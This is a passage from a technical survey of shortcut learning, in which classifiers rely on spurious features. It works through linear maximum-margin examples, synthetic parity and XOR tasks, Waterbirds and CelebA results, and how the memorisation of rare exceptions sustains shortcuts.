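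These figures follow the usual definition, which leaves the bias out of what is minimised. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent treats a learned bias like any other weight, so its limit minimises w_c² + w_s² + b². When the faint positive has the spurious feature, this gives a core weight of 0.83, a spurious weight of 1.67 and a bias of −0.83, and the classifier mislabels negatives that have the feature and c above −1. When the clear positive has the feature instead, including the bias does not change the result.

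### A fifth example and the limits of the model

The shortcut is much weaker if the training data contain another fairly hard positive example without the spurious feature. Adding one at (0.5, 0) to the dataset with the faint carrier introduces the condition 0.5w_c + b ≥ 1. Combined with the condition for the faint negative, this raises w_c to 2/0.7, or 2.86. The spurious weight falls to 0.86 and the bias is −0.43. A negative example at c = −0.2 that receives the spurious feature now scores −0.14, so the classifier labels it correctly.

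| Positive examples (c, s) | Core weight | Spurious weight | Bias | Negatives with s = 1 get the wrong label if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0.2, 1) | 0.69 | 1.72 | −0.86 | c > −1.25 |
| (3, 1) and (0.2, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | never |
| (3, 0), (0.2, 1) and (0.5, 0) | 2.86 | 0.86 | −0.43 | c > −0.15 |

The same algebra works for an extra positive at (h, 0) for any h from 0.2 to 2.2. The core weight is 2/(h + 0.2), and the classifier mislabels negatives with the spurious feature when c is above −(h − 0.2)/2. The harm depends on how much fainter the carrier is than the faintest positive example without the feature. When h is 0.2, the two are equally faint and the spurious weight is zero.

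This is hard to reconcile with the size of the effect in the line experiment. The line was on the 100 hardest images of the class, but the next hardest image had no line and was presumably almost as hard. The linear model would therefore predict a weak shortcut in the limit, whereas the network mislabelled almost all the test images. If the line were on images of medium difficulty, the model would predict no shortcut at all, because harder images without the line would determine the boundary. But Mulchandani and Kim found that errors rose gradually with difficulty.

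One likely reason is that a deep network has no single core input. Hard images are hard in different ways, so learning to recognise a dog in fog may not help much with recognising one seen from behind. In the linear model, any hard example without the spurious feature raises the one core weight, which helps every other hard example. In a network, the 100 hard carriers may have nothing in common except the label and the line. Real training also stops long before the limit. The number of carriers does not affect the maximum-margin solution, because 100 identical examples impose the same condition as one. It does affect the residual sum, and therefore the weights after any finite number of steps.

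The shortcut on easy carriers also fades too slowly in the linear model. The core weight grows with log t while the spurious weight stays bounded, so the ratio of spurious to core weight shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. The line experiment had run for about 62,500 steps by epoch 80 and about 125,000 by epoch 160. Between those epochs log t rises by only about 6%, but reliance on the line fell to almost nothing. Growth of the core weight alone can't account for that drop, and the lower learning rate would have slowed the growth further. The network probably improved its core features, which would correspond to a larger c in the model. The model is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, but is of little use for estimating its size or speed in a deep network.

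### Geometric skew

The idea that a shortcut can be the easier way to fit hard examples predates the line experiment. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers use spurious features even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They began with a dataset in which the core input is always exactly +1 or −1, so it is equally strong in every example. On this dataset, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with the label, as long as a few examples break the correlation.

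Real images vary in difficulty, and this changes the answer. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to MNIST digits using only core features and found that the weights had to be larger the more training examples there were. They found the same for CIFAR-10. Now suppose that most examples follow a shortcut and a minority are exceptions. Let w_all be the smallest weights that fit all the examples with core features alone, and w_min the smallest that fit only the exceptions. The exceptions are fewer, so w_min is much shorter. The cheapest solution is to let the spurious feature handle the majority and use something close to w_min for the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew. If the spurious input is +1 or −1 and q is the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, they proved that

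1 − 2√q ≤ w_s ≤ 1/q − 1

When q is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. When q is 0.9, it is at most 0.11.

In a footnote, they suspect that the required weights grow because larger samples include rarer and harder examples, but they leave the question open. The four examples above show how that would work. Fitting all of them with the core input alone takes a core weight of 5. The spurious feature lowers that weight substantially only when it fits the hard examples. If it fits the faint positive, the other three need a core weight of only 0.63, but if it fits the clear positive instead, the others still need 5.

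The theorem doesn't formally cover the line experiment. It assumes that the spurious feature is independent of the core feature within each class, whereas Mulchandani and Kim chose the carriers by the difficulty of their core features. The theorem's shortcut also covers most of the data, but the experiment's covers only 0.2%. Only the argument about the saving in weights still applies to the experiment.

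Nagarajan and colleagues identified a second cause, statistical skew, which does not depend on hard examples. Early in training all residuals are about equal, so a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time gains weight. Later gradients are so small that this weight takes exponentially long to lose its influence, even where the maximum-margin classifier would ignore the feature. To isolate this effect, they duplicated the examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplication leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged, yet networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line. The position of the boundary examples therefore only partly explains why a network trained for a finite time relies on a spurious feature.

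### Margin control and rival explanations

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on spurious features to the preference for large margins itself. They generated 1,000 training examples. Each had a core input that always equalled the label, a spurious input ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise. A linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On test data where the spurious input agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 epochs.

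The spurious input was so large that a small weight on it gave most examples a wide margin. The classifier used the noise to fit the exceptions, much like the memorisation Bayat and colleagues describe. Puli and colleagues proved that with a large enough spurious input, enough noise inputs and few enough exceptions, the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious input than on the core feature. The model need not be oversized, since this can happen even with fewer weights than training examples.

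Puli and colleagues propose that training should stop rewarding ever larger margins. They tested four loss functions that favour similar margins on all examples, three of their own and one, spectral decoupling, from earlier work by Pezeshki and colleagues. They proved that in their linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. On real data, the four losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. Each figure is an average of only two runs. The accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, and they suggest that large values of both worked better because they kept the margins from growing.

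The proof assumes that the core feature is equally strong in every example, so it doesn't cover differences in difficulty. When the core feature is faint in some examples, a push towards equal margins can favour the shortcut, because the spurious feature raises the faint carrier's margin to the level of the others. Least squares, which pushes every example's margin towards 1, shows this on the four examples with the faint carrier. It gives a core weight of 0.34, a spurious weight of 1.24 and a bias of −0.31, so the classifier mislabels negatives with the spurious feature when c is above −2.74, compared with −1.25 for the maximum-margin classifier. Margin control might therefore help with a shortcut that most examples follow but still fail when the spurious feature appears in only a few hard ones. Trying margin control on the line experiment would test this.

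*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on directions in which the data vary a lot, because a small weight there can change the output a lot. An ordinary penalty on large weights creates the same tendency. Whitening reduces it by rescaling the inputs so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. In an artificial task with a large spurious input, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples.

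A preference for high variance would discourage a network from using a rare mark, because an input that is 1 for 0.2% of the images and 0 for the rest has a variance of only about 0.002. Whitening would enlarge the mark about 22-fold. Frequency-based accounts also have difficulty with rare marks. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks trained on clusters of examples and showed that features of the largest clusters are learned fastest and keep the most influence afterwards. This remained true when they controlled the margins, so they conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only major cause of shortcuts. But in their formula, a cluster's influence shrinks towards zero along with its share of the data. Unlike the residual sum, neither account explains why 100 hard images matter so much more than 100 easy ones.

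### Outliers in real networks

Small groups of unusual examples can also steer the training of deep networks. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss on every training image. At each step they selected the images whose loss had changed most. Many of these formed pairs of groups that shared a strong feature but had different labels, such as planes and other objects photographed against a blue sky. A step that strengthened the link between sky and "plane" lowered the loss on one group and raised it on the other, and the next step reversed this. The swings grew until the loss on the whole dataset spiked, although these images were a small fraction of the data. The same pattern appeared in other image networks and in a language model. The researchers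 sorted the groups by eye, so the evidence that such groups exist is stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

They also fed the network a plain block of sky colour during training. Its response to the block grew quickly and then slowly declined. Their explanation matches the arithmetic of exceptions in the linear model. When the network uses the sky to predict "plane", the planes' residuals shrink and the other images' residuals grow, until the other images dominate the gradient and weaken the sky feature. In a run with a very small learning rate, the oscillation disappeared and the response to such features kept growing.

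That correction was absent from the line experiment because no image outside c1 had the line. Rosenfeld and Risteski's results support the claim that a few poorly fitted examples can dominate the gradient, but in their networks this eventually weakened the spurious feature. Whether outliers strengthen or weaken a shortcut depends on whether the shortcut predicts their labels correctly.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the role of persistent residuals. The edge of stability is a phase in which the learning rate is about as high as the curvature of the loss allows, so the weights oscillate without diverging. Kwag and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked four groups of 50: typical images, images near the boundary between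 the classes, images shifted far from their class average, and typical images with the wrong label. When the network reached the edge of stability, they split the run in two. One copy continued at the same learning rate and the other at half that rate, which took the second copy out of this phase for a while.

With squared-error loss, staying at the edge sped up learning on the shifted and the mislabelled images and slowed it on the other two groups. With cross-entropy, only the mislabelled images benefited, because the network had become confident about the shifted images and their gradients had almost vanished, while those of the mislabelled images remained large. To benefit, a group also needed gradients that pointed the same way. When Kwag and colleagues shifted each image by the same distance but in its own random direction, the shifted group lost its advantage.

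Hard images with the line plausibly meet both conditions, since they keep large residuals and all have the same line. However, Kwag and colleagues did not test a spurious feature, and they used the full dataset for every step, whereas Mulchandani and Kim used small random batches. The trade-off between groups also weakened as the number of classes grew. Kwag and colleagues found that under cross-entropy only the mislabelled images kept a strong influence late in training, which makes it more important to know how many of the 100 hardest images in the line experiment had wrong labels.

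## Synthetic tasks: whether a shortcut fades once the core feature is learned

The line experiment left open whether a network trained with the line on easy examples stops detecting it, or still detects it but gives other features more weight. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with photographs because nobody knows exactly which features they contain. In a synthetic task, researchers build both the core feature and the shortcut, so they can test the network on each one.

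To show that a network learns a spurious feature early, researchers have to measure it during the first part of training. To show that the network still encodes the feature late, they have to recover it from the network's internal activity at the end. But a network can encode a feature without using it, so to show that the network still uses the feature, they also have to change the feature and see whether the network's answers change.

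### Two features built from +1s and −1s

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on lists whose entries are each +1 or −1. One block of positions determines the core feature, a second block determines the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. The label always equals the core feature. The spurious feature matches the label with probability λ and is the opposite otherwise, so the two differ in one example in ten at λ = 0.9 and are uncorrelated at λ = 0.5.

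The second control is the complexity of each feature. A parity feature is the product of all the numbers in its block. Flipping any one of them flips the answer, so knowing all but one gives no information about the label. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the length of the block. A staircase feature is easier to learn because knowing only some of the numbers already helps predict the label. It is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. For the block (1, −1, −1), the terms are 1, −1 and 1, so the answer is +1. Qiu and colleagues typically set a 4-number spurious parity against a 10-number core parity, or a 7-step staircase against a 14-step one.

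Most of their networks had two layers and 100 neurons, and trained on a constant supply of fresh examples. To measure how much a network used each feature, they compared its answers with that feature on balanced data, where the two features are unrelated. To measure how well it encoded the spurious feature, they froze everything below the last layer, retrained that layer on balanced data to predict the spurious feature, and checked how well it did.

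### Slower core learning and a lasting spurious feature

In the parity task, the network's answers first followed the spurious feature and later the core feature. The network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even with a spurious correlation of λ = 0.99. Learning time changed little up to about λ = 0.8, then rose steeply. Simpler spurious features delayed learning more, but one almost as complex as the core feature still slowed it.

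The spurious feature delays learning of the core feature by shrinking the residuals. A network that knows only the spurious feature does best by assigning probability λ to the label that feature indicates. Ordinary examples, a share λ of the data, then have residuals of 1 − λ, while exceptions, a share 1 − λ, have residuals of λ. The average residual is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 0.5 when the features are uncorrelated. Qiu and colleagues found that the gradient on the core feature shrinks in the same proportion, to 4λ(1 − λ) times its uncorrelated value. This factor is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99.

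Some neurons responded to the spurious block early and kept doing so, while the core feature emerged in neurons that had not responded to the spurious block at the start. Image networks showed a similar division. In a network trained on Waterbirds, the last layer relied on 135 neurons when retrained to predict the bird and 72 when retrained to predict the background, with only 6 in common.

Whether the network kept encoding the spurious feature depended on λ, the strength of the spurious correlation. When the correlation was strong, Qiu and colleagues could still recover the feature after long training, even with a penalty on large weights. When λ was about 0.6, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core feature.

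Their simplified model shows why a network can keep responding to a feature that no longer decides its answers. Suppose the core neurons add γ_c to the score for the correct label, and the spurious neurons add γ_s to the score for the label that the spurious feature indicates. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

L = −λ log σ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log σ(γ_c − γ_s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

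At λ = 0.9, the best γ_s is 2.20 when γ_c is zero and 1.11 when γ_c is 5. In the second case the network classifies every exception correctly, because 5 is greater than 1.11, but the spurious feature still shifts its confidence and would determine its answer on any input whose core feature contributed less than 1.11. As γ_c grows without limit, setting the derivative to zero shows that the best γ_s approaches ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 1.10 at λ = 0.9. Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero, but the nonzero limit fits their experiments better.

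Retraining the last layer on balanced data removes most of this remaining influence. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight fell from 0.97 to 0.01 for spurious neurons and from 1.53 to 0.57 for core neurons. The layers below were frozen, so they still encoded the spurious feature, but the output hardly used it.

Two further results limit what can be concluded from the parity task. In the staircase task, the network learned both features at the same time, so a shortcut is not always learned before the core feature. Some repair methods look for exceptions among the examples that a network gets wrong early in training, and on harder staircase data the groups they found overlapped poorly with the real exceptions. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of parity examples, many runs ended with answers that barely followed the core feature. A network can memorise the exceptions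 in a fixed dataset, which it cannot do when it sees new ones at every step.

### The XOR theorem and its assumption about exceptions

Qiu and colleagues' calculations assume that the network has already divided into core and spurious parts. LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid that assumption by following both layers of a small network from random starting weights. In their XOR task, two of each input's d coordinates set the label, one is the spurious feature, and the rest are noise.

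The theorem covers training for about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, which is roughly how long the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no spurious feature. With high probability, accuracy at the end is at least 1 − d^(−C) on ordinary examples and at most d^(−C) on exceptions, for some large constant C. The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches of fresh examples, limits on the learning rate and the number of neurons, and a share of exceptions that shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows.

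The last condition determines whether the shortcut can fade. In the proof, the spurious weight grows at a rate proportional to λ − σ(γ), where γ is the typical margin on ordinary examples. Growth stops when σ(γ) reaches λ, the same level Qiu and colleagues calculated for a network that has learned only the spurious feature. If exceptions are rare enough, training ends before growth stops, and the large margins on ordinary examples meanwhile suppress the core feature. The theorem therefore proves that the network still uses the shortcut after a certain amount of training, but doesn't establish what happens if training continues.

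For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed an idealised single neuron. The core weight starts at a small value w₀ and overtakes the spurious weight at time

τ = log(√γ*/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*), where γ* = log(λ/(1 − λ))

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w₀ is 0.01, τ is about 13 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. The evidence that a full network can do the same comes from simulations. In these, the spurious weights shrank but did not disappear, and the neurons separated into two groups, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

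Fazla and Hashemi proved a more limited result for a linearised network. If the spurious feature is strong and frequent enough, the network initially learns it faster than the core feature. The result supports only the claim about early learning.

### Coloured digits and the evolutionary game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* trains a network to separate coloured images of the handwritten digits 0–4 from those of 5–9. In the training data, 90% of the 0–4 images are red and 90% of the 5–9 images are green. Colour accounts for about 25% of the variation between the images and the digit group for about 17%. The network's answers followed colour early in training and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images kept colour dominant, although the noise carried no information about the label.

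The paper models training as a game in which each example is a player with two strategies, one that mainly trains a core subnetwork and one that mainly trains a shortcut subnetwork. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, and examples occasionally switch at random. Under the model's conditions, nearly all examples end up with the shortcut strategy if each step uses the whole dataset, and with the core strategy if each step uses a small random batch.

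These theorems are weaker evidence than the XOR proof about how a network acquires a shortcut, because they assume that the two subnetworks already exist and that each example must favour one of them. The batch-size experiment is also indirect. Networks trained on the whole dataset at once scored 97.10% on test data, those trained in batches of 128 scored 98.06%, and both fitted the training data perfectly. But the test data kept the usual link between colour and digit, so the difference of about one percentage point is little evidence of how much either network used colour. The per-example gradients were more informative, as they grouped the images by colour after full-dataset training and by digit after small-batch training.

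### Large learning rates and the weight of exceptions

A high learning rate also makes training noisier. Barsbey and colleagues (ICCV 2025) tested its effect on a parity problem in which 10% of the training examples were exceptions. They trained networks to fit every training example, then tested them on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Accuracy rose with the learning rate. On image datasets, a high learning rate worked at least as well as changing the batch size, momentum, weight penalties or loss function.

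The equilibrium in the XOR analysis helps explain when the proposed mechanism, in which exceptions come to dominate the loss, would weaken the shortcut. At λ = 0.9, a network that uses only the spurious feature is at equilibrium when its margin is 2.20, where ordinary examples and exceptions pull the spurious weight equally hard in opposite directions. If large steps carry the margin to 5, the exceptions pull about 16 times as hard as the ordinary examples, and the spurious weight falls. Small steps are less likely to overshoot the equilibrium.

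Their evidence for this mechanism is a strong correlation. Networks in which exceptions at some point made up a larger share of the batch loss did better on the balanced test. But the learning rate could affect both quantities separately. Capping the loss on exceptions while keeping the learning rate high would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, the benefit should disappear.

Feature attributions, which estimate how much each pixel affects the output, supported the claim that networks use the core feature more at high learning rates. On coloured digits, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 relied on colour early in training and less so later, while one trained at 0.001 did not make the same shift. Barsbey and colleagues found that neurons in the last hidden layer distinguished the true classes better at high learning rates, so these networks also encoded the core feature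 better.

### How predictive a cue is early in training

If early learning determined which features a network uses, keeping a spurious feature unpredictive at first should protect the network from relying on it later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by laying textures over CIFAR-10 photographs. Each class had its own texture, and a photograph carried the texture that matched its label with probability p. They tested the networks on conflict images, where the texture and the object belonged to different classes, and recorded how often the answer matched the texture and how often it matched the object.

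They trained two kinds of network at different values of p, then continued training on images whose texture was highly predictive of the label.

| Value of p in early training | Further epochs with a reliable texture | Answers following the object | Answers following the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.2% | 99.4% |
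| 0.10 | 48 | 0% | 100% |

With ten classes, a texture that matches the label 10% of the time carries no information about it. Networks first trained with such a texture relied on texture much less, but one epoch with a reliable texture removed most of the benefit, so the current training data mattered far more than the early training. Qiu and colleagues found the reverse, that the core feature eventually takes over. The difference probably comes from the exceptions, the examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label. Their experiments had a steady supply of exceptions, which kept the core feature useful, whereas a nearly perfect texture leaves almost no error for the object's shape to correct.

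Park and colleagues also tested whether networks encode the object separately from whether a classifier uses it. They froze networks that other researchers had trained and fitted only a final classifier to images with textures. On conflict images, the classifier's prediction matched the object 56.9% of the time when p was 0.10, but only 11.4% when the texture always matched the label. Because the frozen networks were the same in both cases, they encoded enough about the object to support the higher accuracy, but the classifier fitted to images whose texture always matched the label did not use that information.

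### Prediction depth and chest drains

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier method, which looks for easy features in a network's layers, to detect shortcuts during training. The method measures an image's prediction depth, the number of layers the network needs before its answer settles. To find it, researchers classify the image at each layer by comparing it with the training images whose representations at that layer are most similar to its own, and take the earliest layer after which the answer stays the same.

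Murali and colleagues began with stacked images in which the top half was a spurious feature that perfectly predicted the label and the bottom half was the core feature. They then tested the networks with the top half blanked out. When the core feature was a coat or a dress, with a mean depth of 3.9, training with a spurious handwritten digit of depth 2.2 reduced accuracy to 50.75%, which is no better than guessing. Training with a spurious photograph of a plane or a car, with a depth of 6.8, left accuracy at 98.95%. They conclude that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier than the core feature. That may hold for fully trained networks on such data, but Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that a spurious feature of nearly equal difficulty can still slow learning of the core feature.

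The medical test used chest X-rays and a network trained to detect pneumothorax, in which air around the lung causes the lung to collapse. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a drain in the image predicts the diagnosis without being a sign of the disease. The network had suspicious peaks in prediction depth at layers 4 and 40 after the first epoch, and these stayed about the same size throughout training. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks.

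The finished network also did worse on diseased patients without drains. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for diseased patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without, using the same healthy patients in both comparisons. Some of that gap could come from other differences between the patients, since Murali and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical images with and without drains. A low prediction depth is not enough to identify a shortcut, because an easy core feature would also produce one. Murali and colleagues treat an early peak as suspicious mainly when the task is difficult for human experts.

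### Encoding, use and the missing test of carriers

Studies also differ in what they mean by encoding. Qiu and colleagues test whether a new last layer can recover the feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) measures how much each part of the network adds to the error on clean test images. They trained some layers on clean data and others on data with a spurious feature, such as a faint digit in the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Early layers added error mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing core features. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. A shortcut can therefore persist because later layers have lost the core feature, and retraining the last layer would then not be enough to remove it.

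| Study | Learned early | Still encoded late | Still used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Yes, sometimes alongside the core feature | Yes, if the correlation is strong | No, given fresh data |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Proved | Yes, in simulations | Proved for very rare exceptions and a limited run |
| Evolutionary-game paper | Yes | Depends on batch size | Less, unless the images are noisy |
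| Barsbey and colleagues | Yes | Measured for the core feature | Less at high learning rates |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, if the texture is predictive | Measured for the core feature | Yes, if the texture stays reliable |
| Murali and colleagues | Yes, within two epochs | Suggested by lasting peaks | Yes |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | Not measured | Yes, mostly in early layers | Yes |

None of these studies varies the difficulty of the carriers (the examples that contain the shortcut) while keeping their number fixed. They vary how hard a whole feature is, how often it agrees with the label, or how the network trains. In the parity and XOR tasks, the core feature is equally clear in every example, so the carriers don't differ in difficulty. Park and colleagues assigned textures regardless of how hard each photograph was. The chest drains may be an accidental case of hard carriers. A drain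 lets the lung expand again, so the X-ray may then show little of the disease, but Murali and colleagues did not measure this.

The staircase task could provide the missing test. Its early terms are the easiest to learn, so an example is hard if those terms favor the wrong label and the later terms are needed to reach the right one. Researchers could add a mark to 100 such examples of one class, or to 100 examples on which all the terms agree, and then measure throughout training whether the model encodes the mark and, separately, whether it uses the mark to classify. Unlike the hardest photographs in CIFAR-10, these examples would all have correct labels.

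## Waterbirds: when the hard examples are the ones without the spurious feature

In the line experiment, hard images contained the spurious feature and no training image contradicted it. In Waterbirds, nearly every bird appears on the land or water background that matches its class. These birds are mostly easy examples, and the hard examples are the few birds on the wrong background. Networks trained on Waterbirds still misclassify many birds on the wrong background at test time, but the hard examples contribute to this failure differently than in the line experiment.

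### The dataset and its rare groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

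| Group | Training images | Follows the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | No |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Yes |

The 240 exceptions make up 5% of the 4,795 images. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background, so the rare groups have enough birds to measure accuracy reliably.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a 50-layer image network already trained on other photographs. By the end, it classified every training image correctly and its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. When they stopped training early, it correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images and 6.7% of its test images. The network therefore fits most exceptions late. Between the two stopping points, worst-group accuracy rose by about 93 percentage points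 on training images and 53 on test images, so what the network learned from the exceptions transferred only partly to new birds, and the rest looks like memorisation.

Preventing the network from fitting the exceptions doesn't solve the problem. With a very strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and only 21.3% in testing. The penalty discouraged the weights needed to fit every image, and average loss was lowest when the network misclassified most of a small group. Sagawa and colleagues reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy by combining the penalty with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method that minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image.

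### Larger models and the cost of memorising

The claim that larger networks do worse on rare groups comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). An overparameterised model has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. The researchers trained models of many sizes with a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

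The CelebA task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, and blond men were rare in the data. The models were 10-layer image networks with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group at test time, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. For Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on between 1 and 10,000 random features, which were computed from the output of a fixed, pre-trained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models that fitted all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as model size increased.

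Their explanation is that a large model can fit the training data in many ways, and training favours the one that requires the least memorisation. Suppose the background is a clean signal and 50 of 1,000 birds are exceptions. A model that relies on the background has to memorise those 50. If the bird itself is hard to make out and points to the wrong class in 16% of the images, a model that relies on the bird has to memorise about 160. Roughly 150 of those are carriers, which a model that relies on the background can fit without memorising them. Hard carriers therefore matter in this account too, even though the model ends up memorising the exceptions.

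Sagawa and colleagues made this precise for a linear classifier with one core input, one spurious input and many noise inputs that differ from example to example. To memorise an example, the classifier puts weight on that example's own noise, which makes the weights larger. If n_min is the number of exceptions, n the number of training examples and σ² the typical squared length of an example's noise, they showed that

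some classifier using only the spurious and noise inputs has ‖w‖² ≤ C₁ + C₂ n_min/σ²

every classifier using only the core and noise inputs has ‖w‖² ≥ C₃ n/σ²

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. When exceptions are rare enough, relying on the spurious input takes smaller weights, and the maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest weights. They proved that with enough noise inputs, the worst-group error is then at least two thirds. With no noise inputs, reweighted training can keep it below one quarter. The proof requires a nearly clean spurious input and at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, far fewer than in Waterbirds, so for realistic proportions the evidence comes from the experiments.

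In simulations with 10% exceptions, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for the largest models. When Sagawa and colleagues made the spurious feature uninformative, or made all groups the same size, larger models did better on the worst group.

Reweighting fails in large models because it multiplies a gradient that memorisation has already brought close to zero. An exception with a residual of 0.001 has little effect even if its loss is multiplied by twenty. In the linear case, the reweighted and unweighted losses lead to the same maximum-margin classifier. Subsampling, which discards images until all groups are as small as the smallest, works better because it changes which rule requires the least memorisation. With 56 images in each Waterbirds group, the background no longer predicts the class, and a model that relied on it would have to memorise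 half the data.

This left Sagawa and colleagues with under 5% of the images in each dataset. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger models also did better on the worst group when trained this way.

The result about size does not carry over to ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size when they trained without reweighting. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues varied the width and depth of several kinds of image and text networks under ordinary training. Larger networks were never clearly worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error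 than one with 18 layers, while size neither helped nor hurt networks trained from scratch. Pre-training may give larger networks better core features, which would make it easier for them to rely on the bird. Extra capacity makes memorisation possible, but whether it raises worst-group error depends on the loss and on the features the network starts with.

### A core feature, a spurious feature and noise

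Bayat and colleagues isolated the role of memorisation by switching it on and off in an artificial task. Each input has the form

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε)

The core feature x_y depends only on the label y, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature x_a depends only on an attribute a, which is also +1 or −1 and equals y with probability ρ. The remaining d numbers, ε, are random noise with standard deviation σ_ε, drawn separately for each example. In the cow and camel example, they would be pixels that show neither the animal nor the background. The factor γ enlarges the spurious feature so that the classifier learns it faster. In Bayat and colleagues' experiment, ρ was 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing, and γ was 5.

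Without noise, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and got the ordinary examples right. The exceptions then dominated the loss and moved the classifier to the core feature, and by the end it classified both kinds of test example correctly. With noise, it began the same way but fitted the exceptions using their individual noise. Training loss still reached zero, but the classifier failed on new exceptions.

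This follows from the residuals. In a training set with 900 ordinary examples and 100 exceptions, the core feature might add 1 to the score for the correct label while the spurious feature adds 2.2 to the score for the label it indicates. Each ordinary example then has a margin of 3.2 and a residual of 0.039, and each exception has a margin of −1.2 and a residual of 0.77. The residuals total about 35 for the ordinary examples and 77 for the exceptions, so the pull on the core weight is about 112. The pull on the spurious weight is 5 × (35 − 77), or about −210, so the next step reduces that weight.

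Now suppose the classifier has also learned each exception's noise, which adds 5 to that exception's margin. Each exception's residual falls to 0.022, so the 100 exceptions contribute a total of only 2.2. The pull on the core weight drops to 37, and the pull on the spurious weight becomes 5 × (35 − 2.2), or about +165. Once memorised, the exceptions do little to correct the shortcut, and the easy carriers strengthen the shortcut slightly until their residuals vanish.

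### The theorem and its missing condition

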